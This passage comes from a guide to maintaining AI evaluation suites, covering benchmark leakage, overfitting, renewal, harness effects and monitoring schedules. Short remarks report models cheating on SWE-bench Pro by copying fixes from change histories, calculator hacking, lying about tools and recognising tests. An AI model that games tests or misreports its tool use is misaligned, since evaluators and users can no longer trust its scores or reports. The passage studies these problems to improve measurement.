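Leakage here means test items or their answers have entered a model's training data. (The label leakage in the sepsis model was a different fault in that model's inputs.) SWE-bench Verified was at high risk because its tasks and solutions are public.

OpenAI first noticed signs of leakage when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. Those tasks alone are worth 6.2 points. In one of them, a Django task, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that wasn't in the description. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Faulty tasks therefore make leakage more damaging, because a model that remembers the original solution can pass tests that reject other correct answers.

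To look for leakage more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task, for up to 15 turns each. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so in one case when given only the task's ID. This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how much this raised their scores. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

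OpenAI withdrew that recommendation less than five months later in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to 8 July, the same week that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has an interest in which tests people use to judge its models, but an outside audit also found serious faults. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that 15% to 24% of tasks are unsolvable.

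The best score on those public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were impossible, no model should have scored above 70%. Some did partly because some broken tasks accept incomplete solutions. Some models also cheated. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. A score higher than the faulty tasks should allow is a reason to suspect leakage or cheating.

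Another check is to compare items that a developer could have seen with items it couldn't. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in its three easier tiers. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those 237 problems and 42% of the other 53. In Tier 4 it did worse on the problems that OpenAI had, solving 25% of those 28 and 55% of the other 20. Neither difference was statistically significant. That is only mildly reassuring, because with 53 held-out problems the first comparison could not reliably detect a gap smaller than about 21 points.

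Using unsolved problems in a test suite keeps the answers out of training data only until the problems are solved. By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the problems in FrontierMath Erdős, according to Epoch AI (2026). None of the models Epoch AI had tested was trained on data recent enough to include those solutions, but future models may be.

### Overfitting through reuse

A private test can also become less reliable if a team uses it to choose between versions. Suppose the pharmacy writes 20 versions of its assistant's instructions, all of which would get 84% right in the long run. It runs each version on the same 500 questions and keeps the one with the highest score. If any two versions disagree on 10% of the questions, the standard deviation of the difference between their scores is √(0.10/500), or 1.4 points. Each version's share of that variation is 1.4/√2, or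 1.0 point. The winner's expected score depends on how many versions the team tried.

| Candidates | Winner's expected score | Expected score on fresh questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.0% | 84% |
| 5 | 85.2% | 84% |
| 20 | 85.9% | 84% |
| 100 | 86.5% | 84% |

The pharmacy would report a gain of about 2 points that its customers would never notice. The inflation is worse if staff read the failed questions and edit the instructions to correct those answers. Correcting 15 answers this way adds 3 points, even if no other answer improves.

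Reporting a model's best result has a similar effect. The scores in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra are the highest from any reasoning effort setting. On a test with only 41 problems, picking the best of several settings could easily add a few points.

The best-known check for this kind of overfitting is *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), by Recht, Roelofs and colleagues. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, had been the standard test for image recognition for almost a decade, and researchers had tuned many models on the same images. Recht's team followed the original procedure to build a new test set, and accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. Surprisingly, the ranking of the models hardly changed. Each point gained on the old images corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new ones, whereas overfitting should have made the newer models' gains shrink.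 The team concluded that the new images were slightly harder. In 2020, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues traced most of the drop to a statistical bias in how Recht's team had matched the new images to the old ones, which left about 3.6 points unexplained.

The result is less reassuring for the pharmacy, because the usual ImageNet test has 50,000 images, and a suite of 500 questions becomes unreliable after far fewer comparisons. With the same 10% disagreement, choosing the best of 10,000 equally good models on the ImageNet test would inflate the winner's score by only about 0.4 points.

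### Changed use

Even if every item is correct, private and difficult enough, a suite can go out of date when the mix of questions users ask changes. Suppose 90% of the pharmacy's test questions are about deliveries, which the assistant gets right 90% of the time, and 10% are about doses, which it gets right 60% of the time. The assistant scores 87% on the suite. If dose questions grow to 30% of real traffic, its accuracy for customers falls to 81%, but its score on the suite is still 87%.

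Williams and colleagues measured how older, less representative test inputs affect forecasts of a new model's harm rates. They normally made these forecasts by having the model continue recent ChatGPT conversations, but they also tried 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Across three models, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 1.75 with the recent conversations and 2.44 with WildChat.

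Age explains only part of this difference, because the two sources also have different users. WildChat's users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their conversations (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*). People with sensitive questions may have stayed away. The conversations are also short. About two thirds of the sample had only one or two messages from the user, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

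The forecasts from WildChat were worst for misbehaviour involving tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tools. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large in six such categories as in the rest. A few extreme cases probably dominate that figure, since the average error across all their misalignment categories was a factor of 3.6. The old conversations still revealed GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one. Williams and colleagues could also use them to predict which of two models would behave better, and were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

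### A stale test or a better model?

When a new version scores higher, the pharmacy can check whether the gain is real by writing new questions with the same mix of topics and difficulty, then running both versions on the original set and the new one. Here are possible results with 500 questions in each set.

| | Old questions | Fresh questions |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 85% | 82% |
| New version | 93% | 83% |
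| Change | +8 points | +1 point |

The old version scored 3 points lower on the fresh questions than on the old ones, which suggests that the fresh questions are a little harder. Running only the new version would be misleading, because some of its drop on the fresh questions is probably due to their difficulty. The new version beat the old one by 8 points on the old questions and 1 point on the fresh ones, so about 7 points of its gain are specific to the old set. If 10% of the answers in each set change between right and wrong from one version to the other, the standard error of that 7-point difference is about 2 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. With only 100 fresh questions, the standard error would be 3.4 points and the result would be borderline. If the new version had gained 8 points on both sets, the pharmacy could have concluded that it had improved.

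OpenAI made a similar comparison for hacking ability. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. OpenAI was concerned that its models might have seen older vulnerabilities in training, so it built a second set of tests from vulnerabilities of the previous three months.

| | ExploitBench | Fresh set, June to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |
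| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |
| Lead | 21.5 points | 33.5 points |

GPT-6 Astra's lead therefore reflects more than memory of old vulnerabilities, and it is larger than the saturated test showed. Both scores could have dropped steeply because the old set had leaked into training data or because the new set has harder items. Testing a model trained before either set existed could help separate these causes, because any drop in its score would have to come from difficulty or chance.

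Results on new problems also suggest that the progress in mathematics is real. First Proof (2026) gives AI systems ten new research problems in each batch. In October, GPT-6 Astra solved seven, two more than OpenAI's model had solved in the previous batch. A model that had only memorised old answers would be unlikely to solve seven new problems, though the improvement of two between batches could easily be chance.

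New questions written to the old specification can't reveal changes in use, because they reproduce the old mix of topics. To detect those changes, the pharmacy also needs a sample of current traffic. If the model recognizes the old questions as a test, it will probably recognize new ones in the same format, so neither comparison is likely to expose evaluation awareness.

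## How can a test suite be renewed without losing comparison with the past?

A team that replaces all its questions at once can't tell whether a change in the score comes from the model or the questions, but a suite that never changes becomes outdated. A common compromise is to split the suite into parts and replace the questions in each at a different rate, as the pharmacy might do.

| Part | Contents | How it changes | Purpose |
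|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor set | 200 questions on every topic and level of difficulty, with answers that should stay true | Staff only repair or remove faulty items | Links scores from different versions of the suite |
| Rolling set | 300 questions drawn at random from recent conversations | Staff replace the 50 oldest each month | Measures quality in current use |
| Private reserve | 300 questions that the assistant's developers never see | Staff open it twice a year | Reveals overfitting to the other parts |

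The pharmacy should report the anchor score separately, because the anchor questions will gradually leak or become too easy.

Large benchmarks also keep reserves. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI models on unfamiliar puzzles, reports record scores only on its semi-private and private sets, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes SWE-bench Pro as 1,865 tasks from public, held-out and commercial projects. But a reserve is not completely private if the model runs on someone else's servers, because each test sends the questions there. The pharmacy's contract should therefore forbid the vendor from training on those questions. Questions that the assistant failed no longer belong in the reserve once developers have read them.

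### Linking two versions of a suite

Linking means putting scores from different tests on a common footing. The most direct way is to give both tests to the same model:

1. Before switching models, run the outgoing model on the old suite and on the new one, with the same harness, grader and settings.
2. Run its successor on the new suite.
3. Compare the two models on the new suite only.

Suppose the outgoing model scores 88% on the old suite and 71% on the new one, and its successor scores 74% on the new one. The successor gained 3 points, but a chart that joined 88% to 74% would show a drop of 14, because the change of questions lowered the score by 17. If the new suite has 500 questions and exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of them, the standard error of the gain is 1.4 points, so the true gain is plausibly between about zero and 6 points.

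Errors build up when a team links many versions in a row. After four renewals of this kind, the total gain has a standard error of about 2.8 points. A direct comparison between the first model and the latest one avoids this, but a vendor may have withdrawn the first model by then. The pharmacy could keep a copy of an open-weight model and run it on every new suite to track how difficult the questions are.

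LiveBench, a language-model benchmark that regularly changes its questions, does this on a larger scale. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) describes keeping 40 to 50 models on the leaderboard and running them on about 200 questions each month.

If the outgoing model is withdrawn before anyone can run it on the new suite, only the anchor set can link the old and new suites. Both models will have answered its 200 questions, but a 3-point gain on them would have a standard error of 2.2 points, so the pharmacy could easily miss a gain of that size.

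### Item response theory

Percentages are an awkward scale for linking. Adding back the 17 points would give the successor 91% on the old suite, which is plausible, but a successor with 86% on the new suite would get 103%. Item response theory, which educational testers developed for exams, avoids such results by estimating the ability of each test taker and the difficulty of each item on one scale. In its two-parameter form, the chance of a correct answer is:

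P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. With a = 1, a model whose ability is one unit higher has a 73% chance.

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that a = 1 and that all the questions in a suite are equally hard. The outgoing model's score of 88% on the old suite puts it ln(0.88/0.12), or 1.99 units, above that suite's difficulty. Its score of 71% on the new suite puts it 0.90 units above the new suite's difficulty, so the new questions are about 1.10 units harder. The successor's score of 74% on the new suite puts it 1.05 units above the new suite's difficulty and therefore about 2.14 units above the old suite's. Its expected score on the old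 suite is just under 90%. A successor that scored 86% on the new suite would be expected to score 95% on the old one.

In practice, evaluators estimate a and b for each item from the answers of many models. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) suggests that this could reduce the effect of mislabelled items, which count as much as any other item in plain accuracy. If an item has a wrong reference answer, better models may fail it as often as worse ones, or more often, so its discrimination will be low or negative. Listing such items is an easy way to find ones that may need repair.

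The theory's assumptions often fail for AI models. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that under this formula, a model with higher ability has a better chance on every item. Suppose instead that the outgoing model gets 90% of delivery questions and 60% of dose questions right, while its successor gets 85% and 75%. On a suite with 90% delivery questions and 10% dose questions, the outgoing model scores 87% and the successor 84%. On an even mix, the outgoing model scores 75% and the successor 80%. To account for such differences, the paper also places models and items on a map, where a model has a better chance on items closer to it. A simpler precaution is to run the successor on the old suite too and compare the results by topic.

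An item's difficulty also has to be the same for every model, which is no longer true once the answer has leaked to the newer ones. A method from *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) could help find such items. The paper compared versions of a benchmark in different languages. It used as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages, put each language on the same scale as English using these anchors, and then tested every other item for a remaining shift in difficulty. The pharmacy could compare older and newer models in the same way. A question may have leaked if, on the scale set by the anchors, it is much easier for newer models than for older ones. The test will miss the leak if most of the anchors have leaked too.

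The pharmacy probably has too little data for any of this. With only five versions of its assistant, each question gets between zero and five correct answers, which is a very rough measure of difficulty. The pharmacy could also run a few dozen open-weight models on its questions, but related models share many of their mistakes, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated models would. Most small teams would do better to run the outgoing model on both suites.

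Item response theory is also a poor guide to which safety questions to keep. If every version of a model so far has refused to give a lethal dose, the question that tests this adds almost nothing to the estimates of ability, but a future failure on it would still matter.

### Adding, retiring and repairing items

New questions for the rolling set should come from a random sample of traffic, with personal details removed. Two pharmacists should write the answers independently and discard any question they can't agree on. Each question needs a record of its topic, source, date and the evidence for its answer, so that staff know which questions to check when a leaflet changes.

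Staff should remove questions from the rolling set according to their age, whether or not the assistant gets them right. Suppose the assistant scores 84% on the 300 questions, and staff replace 50 that it always gets right with 50 that it gets right 70% of the time. The score drops to 79%, though the assistant hasn't changed. Removing questions that it always fails would raise the score. Staff can retire a question early if its answer has leaked or is no longer correct, but they should relink the scores afterwards. They can move easy questions about serious matters to the regression suite.

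If only the reference answer is wrong, staff can correct it, but they need to regrade the saved answers from all earlier model versions. If ten of 500 questions have wrong reference answers and staff regrade only the newest version, its score can rise by up to 2 percentage points while the others stay the same. If the wording of the question changes, the saved answers no longer apply and the question counts as a new item.

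An incident should produce a family of tests. Suppose the assistant recommends an adult dose of cough syrup for a child because the customer gave the child's age several messages earlier. The exact conversation becomes one test, and others vary the medicine, the child's age, the language and how many messages earlier the age was given. The family also needs conversations about adults, because an assistant that started recommending the child's dose to everyone would pass all the other tests. About a third of the family should go into the reserve, so that developers can't tune their repair to those tests.

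The rest of the family belongs in the regression suite. If staff instead added 30 such tests to the 300 rolling questions and the assistant failed them all, its score would drop from 84% to 76%. Nearly one in ten questions would then be about children's cough syrup, a larger share than in real conversations.

### Questions from models and from adversaries

Having a language model write the questions is much faster, but its reference answers may be wrong, and its questions may be too similar to each other or too different from what customers ask. White and colleagues also cite evidence that when language models judge answers, they often favour their own and longer ones. Human volunteers may keep to a few topics or write poor prompts.

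LiveBench avoids some of these problems by using programs to make questions whose answers are known from the start. For example, a program adds typing errors to the abstract of a recent paper, and the model has to restore the original. The pharmacy could misspell drug names in real questions and keep the pharmacist's answers. The method works only for questions with a definite right answer, so it can't test whether the assistant explains a risk tactfully.

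Adversarial collection means keeping questions because a model failed them. It finds weaknesses efficiently but makes comparisons unfair to that model. Suppose an old and a new version each answer 84% of questions correctly, with 5% answered correctly only by the old version and 5% only by the new one. If testers keep only the questions that the old version got wrong, it scores 0% on them and the new version scores 31% (5 out of every 16), although neither is better. Testers can avoid this by leaving the version used to select the questions out of the comparison, or by spending the same effort on finding failures in both versions.

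### Benchmarks that renew themselves

Several public benchmarks add dated questions so that testers can choose ones written after a model's training data ends.

| Benchmark | Source of new items | Refresh |
|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | Recent competitions, papers, news and datasets | Plans to replace a sixth of its questions each month |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming contests | Adds problems after their release |
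| SWE-bench-Live | Faults reported in open-source software | Planned monthly updates at launch |
| SWE-rebench | Code projects on GitHub | Extracts tasks continuously |

LiveBench replaces its oldest and currently easiest tasks first, and keeps new questions private for a month. It aims for questions that the best models get right 30% to 70% of the time. This keeps the test difficult, but a model that scores 65% may be much better than one that scored 65% two years earlier. The mix of tasks has changed too. White and colleagues described 18 tasks in six categories, while *Position* (2026), a paper on claims of record performance, collected results for 21 datasets in seven categories.

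Renewal can also be slower than planned. White and colleagues planned to replace a sixth of LiveBench's questions each month, which would have replaced most of the benchmark in five months. Their results include models from late November 2024, about five months after launch, but by then they had completed two updates, which added 90 questions and replaced 132 of about 1,000.

SWE-bench-Live automates much of the work of building new tasks. According to *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025), 68 experts took about a year to build the 1,632 tasks in an earlier benchmark, Multi-SWE-bench. The SWE-bench-Live system collects pairs of fault reports and repairs, and an AI agent then sets up each project so that its tests run. The agent installs only software packages that existed when the fault was still present, because newer ones might not work with the old code. A task qualifies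 if at least one test fails before the repair and passes after it, with the same results in repeated runs. The first release had 1,319 tasks from 93 projects. SWE-rebench, which is also automatic, has more than 21,000 tasks from 3,468 projects, according to the survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025).

These checks remove tests that give inconsistent results. They can't detect a test that requires details missing from the task description, which was the most common fault OpenAI found when it audited SWE-bench Verified. An automated benchmark can therefore have new tasks and still include many unfair ones.

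The evidence that fresh questions matter is fairly strong for programming contests. White and colleagues cite studies in which models did far worse on problems published after their training data ended. On older problems, the models' success was closely related to how often the problem appeared on GitHub. The evidence is weaker for larger programming tasks. Zhang, He and colleagues found that the same combinations of agent and model consistently did worse on SWE-bench-Live than on SWE-bench, and suggest overfitting to the older test. But SWE-bench covers only 12 projects, so the new tasks may be harder or less familiar. Models could also have seen some of the new tasks in training, since the oldest dated from January 2024, well over a year before SWE-bench-Live was released.

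### Limits on reuse

Renewal is expensive, so teams also try to make each set of questions last longer, for example by revealing less about the results. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposed a rule for competitions in which entrants submit many models to the same leaderboard. An entrant's displayed score changes only when a new submission beats their previous best by a significant margin, so small lucky gains don't influence the next attempt.

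When the pharmacy picked the best of 20 equally good sets of instructions, the winner seemed about 2 points better than it was. Suppose it instead starts from equally good current instructions and applies this rule with a margin of 2.8 points, or two standard errors of a difference. The displayed score then stays the same about 80% of the time. The rule also hides a real gain of 1 point, though several such gains will show up once their total passes the margin.

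*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of items this method needs grows roughly in proportion to M/ε³, where M is the number of accounts an entrant uses and ε is the largest acceptable error. Halving ε takes about eight times as many items, compared with four times for an ordinary sample. Five engineers who each keep their own best score count as five accounts, so the pharmacy should keep one shared record.

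Another way is to set a budget. In continuous integration, software teams automatically test every change to their code. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (2019) describes a system that calculates how many test items a team needs and sends an alarm, for example by email, when it has used a test set too many times. Here is a simple worst-case version of the calculation, for a developer who learns only whether each of H tests passed:

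n = ln(2^H/δ)/(2ε²)

δ is the acceptable chance that any measured score is more than ε too high. Each result can lead the developer in one of two directions, so H results allow up to 2^H paths. The guarantee has to cover all of them. With ε at 5 points and δ at 5%, ten tests require about 2,000 items and fifty require about 7,500. With the pharmacy's 500 questions, ten tests leave a worst-case error of 10 points.

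The ImageNet results suggest that actual overfitting is usually much smaller. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* also describes techniques that can cut the number of items needed by up to a factor of 100. *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* (2021) gives a stricter rule for the final test of a new model, which is to use each test set only once or hide it completely from the developer. The pharmacy could apply this rule to its reserve and a looser budget to everything else.

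### What to renew for each goal

| Goal | Keep the same | Renew |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Marking rules | Medicines, services and the mix of topics |
| Robustness | Number and kinds of rewordings in the main score | Devices, dialects and tool failures |
| Reliability | Number of tries and time limits | Longer tasks and new patterns of use |
| Fairness | Definitions of groups and the measure of the gap | Questions, names and other signs of group membership |
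| Safety | List of forbidden outcomes and scale of severity | Attacks, tools and kinds of misuse |

Fairness sets need stable definitions because moving even one person between groups can change the measured gap between them. Suppose the hospital has 60 sepsis patients under 70, 20 aged 70 to 74 and 20 aged 75 or over, and the score flags 85%, 80% and 65% of them. If "older" means 75 or over, the gap between younger and older patients is about 19 points. If the hospital changes the definition to 70 or over, the gap shrinks to 12.5 points, although the score still flags the same patients. A hospital that has to change a definition should report the gap under both definitions for a while, and recalculate past results if it still has the patients' ages.

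Safety test sets need to be renewed most often, because people invent new attacks and each new tool creates new ways to cause harm. Old attacks should stay in the regression suite but be scored separately from new ones. If 100 old attacks never succeed and 20 new ones succeed half the time, the combined success rate is only 8%, which hides the 50% rate for new attacks. To compare two model versions on new threats, testers should give the red team the same number of hours with each.

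Robustness test sets need to include conditions that the system is about to meet, such as a new brand of thermometer. Each new condition should have its own score at first, so that the main score stays comparable with past scores.

### Versioning the harness

Changing the harness can affect a score more than changing the model. ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's newest test, consists of simple games that a model must work out without instructions. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same basic interface. ARC Prize also has a "provider adapter", which uses the memory features that a model's developer offers. The results for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the others come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

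| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Much of the difference comes from how much of its earlier work a model can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

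Mixing the columns gives badly wrong comparisons. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including TNW itself, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%, according to Faisal. Comparing that score with GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% would make Claude Fable 5.2 seem 19 points behind, although it beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points under equal conditions.

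Both harnesses are useful, because the standard one compares models through the same interface and the adapter is closer to how a customer might use them. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels. The pharmacy should mainly test with its product's harness. With every score, it should store the versions of the harness, questions and grader, as well as the reasoning effort, since GPT-6 Astra's score on the standard harness ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at the maximum.

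If the model, questions and harness all have to change, the team can link them by changing one at a time.

| Model | Questions | Harness | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Old | 88% | |
| Old | New | Old | 71% | −17 points |
| Old | New | New | 76% | +5 points |
| New | New | New | 79% | +3 points |

Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the score rose by 7.6 points on the standard harness but by only 0.1 points with the adapter, where it was already near the maximum.

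## How often should the tests run, and what must follow a failure?

A fault harms people from the day it begins until someone fixes it. That period includes the wait for the next test, the time to collect enough cases, any delay in getting labels, and the time to find and fix the cause. Testing more often shortens only the wait for the next test.

Suppose a test runs every *T* days. A fault that begins at a random moment then waits *T*/2 days on average for the next test. Write *c* for the cost of one test, *λ* for the average number of new faults per day and *h* for the harm a fault does per day, expressed in money. The average daily cost of testing and waiting is:

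c/T + λhT/2

This is lowest when:

T = √(2c/(λh))

If a test costs $200, four faults begin each year, and each fault does $500 of harm a day, the best interval between tests is √(400/5.48), or 8.5 days. If each fault does $50,000 of harm a day, the interval shrinks to about 20 hours. The formula assumes every test finds the fault, and nobody knows the fault rate *λ* or the daily harm *h* exactly. But because of the square root, a guess wrong by a factor of four changes the interval only by a factor of two.

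Waiting for outcomes prolongs the harm from any fault that only outcomes can reveal, however often the tests run. If outcomes take 30 days to arrive, testing daily instead of weekly shortens the average detection time by three days, out of more than a month. The hospital would gain more from checking its inputs every hour, since a missing blood test or a wrong unit shows up immediately.

Traffic also limits how often tests can usefully run. The hospital has about 100 sepsis cases a month, and detecting a fall in the true positive rate from 80% to 70% takes about 290 cases in each period, or nearly three months' worth. The hospital can still add each month's result to a CUSUM chart, but a single month will rarely show whether the rate has fallen. The pharmacy sends out 10,000 answers a week, so the pharmacist's time limits its testing instead.

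### A schedule for the chat assistant

Attendees at the NIST workshops asked how often monitoring should happen and whether time, events or both should determine this. Rao and colleagues list this as an open question. For the pharmacy, the answer is probably both. Scheduled tests can find changes that nobody announced, such as new customer habits or a vendor's update, while testing after a known change can find a fault before it reaches customers.

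| Dimension | By the clock | After a change |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | A pharmacist marks 200 random answers a week | Both versions answer the 500 fixed questions |
| Robustness | The assistant answers 200 recent questions in five wordings each month | The same test, plus any new kind of input, such as photographs of labels |
| Reliability | Software checks response times every minute and probes the model every hour | The assistant answers each question ten times |
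| Fairness | A pharmacist marks 100 Spanish answers a week and compares the languages monthly | Both versions answer paired prompts and the Spanish questions |
| Safety | A pharmacist reads flagged conversations and all answers about sedatives and strong painkillers every day | Both versions face the regression suite and new attacks |

A change here means a new model version, edited instructions, a different search tool or a revised leaflet. If the pharmacy changes the grader, it should run the new one on answers that people have already checked. Events outside the pharmacy can also call for tests. A 2022 paper on clinical models by Davis and colleagues suggests having a team watch for changes in guidelines, software, data standards and policies. If a regulator lowers the maximum dose of a painkiller, the pharmacy should test questions about it that day, even though its software hasn't changed.

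About 200 of each week's answers concern sedatives or strong painkillers. Reading about 30 of them a day takes no more time in total than reading all 200 every Friday, and it cuts the longest wait before an answer is checked from a week to a day. At two minutes per answer, reading these answers and the random and Spanish samples takes about 17 hours a week. If the pharmacist has only 12 hours, the pharmacy should halve the random and Spanish samples and keep reading every answer about sedatives or strong painkillers, because a wrong dose can injure someone within hours.

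### Confirming an alarm

Weekly tests will produce some false alarms, so the team should repeat a failed test on fresh cases. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate and the tests are independent, the chance of two false alarms in a row is 0.25%. But if each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real decline, both will detect it only 64% of the time. The second sample should therefore be larger than the first, so that the repeat test is less likely to miss a real decline.

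The team should also check whether the grader has changed, whether all the labels have arrived and whether the system is serving different people. Davis and colleagues describe a model at Vanderbilt that predicts suicidal thoughts and attempts. In its first year, the hospital had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one true case. That number jumped in February 2021, after the hospital had started using the model on a much broader group of patients, and the monthly median from then on was 136. In the original group, the median was still 22.

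Retraining the model because of that jump would have been a mistake. The higher number still matters to a clinic deciding whether screening 136 patients is worthwhile.

### Finding the layer at fault

The most reliable way to locate a fault is to replace one part of the system at a time with its last working version and rerun the failed test cases.

| Layer | Example at the pharmacy | Evidence that the fault is there |
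|---|---|---|
| Data | Customers ask about a new medicine | Old questions still score well and new ones don't |
| Model | The vendor switches to a new version | The score recovers with the old version |
| Serving | Some servers corrupt the output | The same model does better on other servers |
| Product | An engineer shortens the instructions | The score recovers with the old instructions |

If a swap restores only part of the lost score, there may be a second fault. The team should leave that swap in place and try the next one. Overlapping faults, like those in Claude in 2025, are hard to find when engineers look for a single cause.

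Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources and found that the most commonly reported difficulty, raised in 31 of them, was locating the cause of a failure. They recommend giving each request an identifier that stays with it through every layer of the system, and testing the monitoring by deliberately breaking parts of the system. The pharmacy could put an outdated leaflet into a test copy of the assistant and time how long staff take to trace the wrong answers to the leaflet.

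### Limiting the harm

When an alarm concerns dangerous doses, the pharmacy should act before confirming the problem. It can send questions about sedatives and strong painkillers to a pharmacist, who would get about 30 a day. If the alarm is false, the pharmacy has lost a few hours of work. Sending all 10,000 weekly questions to the same pharmacist would leave most customers without an answer.

Switching a system off can also do harm. The sepsis score flags 80 true cases a month, so a one-week pause would remove about 19 correct warnings. Some of those patients would get treatment anyway, because their doctors already suspect sepsis. To weigh a pause against the false alerts, the hospital first needs to estimate how many patients would not be treated without the warning.

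Someone also needs the authority to act on a failure. One workshop attendee asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Naveed and colleagues found that 30 of their 94 sources reported organisational problems, such as unclear responsibilities or missing skills. The pharmacy should decide in advance who may restrict the assistant at night or on a weekend.

### Choosing a repair

| Repair | Suitable when | Wrong when |
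|---|---|---|
| Roll back | The fault came with an update | The facts have changed, or the old version has the same fault |
| Recalibrate | The estimated risks are too high or low but still rank patients well | The ranking has got worse, or an input is broken |
| Retrain | The relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, and there are enough new labels | Labels are few, or the model's own alerts have altered them |
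| Withdraw | The harm is serious and no repair is ready | People would be worse off without the system |

If a medicine's maximum dose has changed, the pharmacy has to update its leaflets. Rolling back the assistant won't help, because the older version has the old dose too.

Recalibration usually raises or lowers the estimates without changing their order, so it can't repair a score that has become worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones. Whether to recalibrate also depends on how the model is used. Davis and colleagues saw signs that actual readmissions at Vanderbilt were falling relative to the number a model predicted, either because care had improved or because the model's calibration had drifted. Recalibrating would hide any real improvement from a hospital that uses such a model to judge its own quality, but doctors who use the estimates to choose treatment need them corrected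 whatever the reason for the fall. The team should also check each subgroup after recalibrating, since a single correction can help one group and not another.

Davis and colleagues warn that retraining discards knowledge in the existing model, can overfit a small dataset and may do no better than recalibration. It can also make a fault permanent. After the laboratory's switch to micromoles, retraining on records with mixed units would build errors into how the model uses creatinine values. The hospital should convert the units and leave the model unchanged.

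A vendor's licence may forbid a hospital from recalibrating or retraining a tool itself. The hospital can still correct the inputs, pause the tool and report the problem. The pharmacy can't retrain a rented model either, but it can change the instructions, the documents or the vendor.

After any repair, the team should rerun the failed test and the tests for the other four goals. Naveed and colleagues also suggest measuring how long recovery took, whether the problem came back and whether the repair caused problems elsewhere. Users also need to know about the repair. Davis and colleagues describe a surgical risk calculator that shows a banner about recent updates, explains what changes to expect and asks for feedback.

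### How much of this runs without people?

Naveed and colleagues divide monitoring into six stages: defining what to watch, observing it, detecting problems, notifying someone, analysing the cause and responding. Alerts and most detection methods run automatically, but people still choose most of the measures and do much of the investigation.

According to the review's abstract, the response stage still involves people substantially, but the few response methods in its sources are mostly automatic. These are mainly guardrails, which block or mask unacceptable outputs, and automated retraining. Both carry out actions that someone chose beforehand, so a person still has to deal with unexpected faults.

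Automating a method also doesn't show that it works. Only nine of the review's sources tested their approach in live production. The evidence is weakest for generative AI, where 46 of 50 sources were non-academic and 33 were tool websites. Sentry, which sells monitoring software, reports that its customers at Anthropic resolve incidents 20% to 30% faster, but the review lists this among the claims that had no formal evaluation.

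Naveed and colleagues recommend automating responses in steps. The software first recommends an action, then carries it out with a person's approval, and acts alone only after it has proved reliable. The pharmacy could sensibly let the software block a suspected lethal dose without approval from the start, since a wrong block does much less harm than a wrong answer.

### What the law requires

| Rule | Applies to | Main duty | Date | Dimensions |
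|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | Monitor throughout the system's lifetime | In practice from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | All five, reliability least directly |
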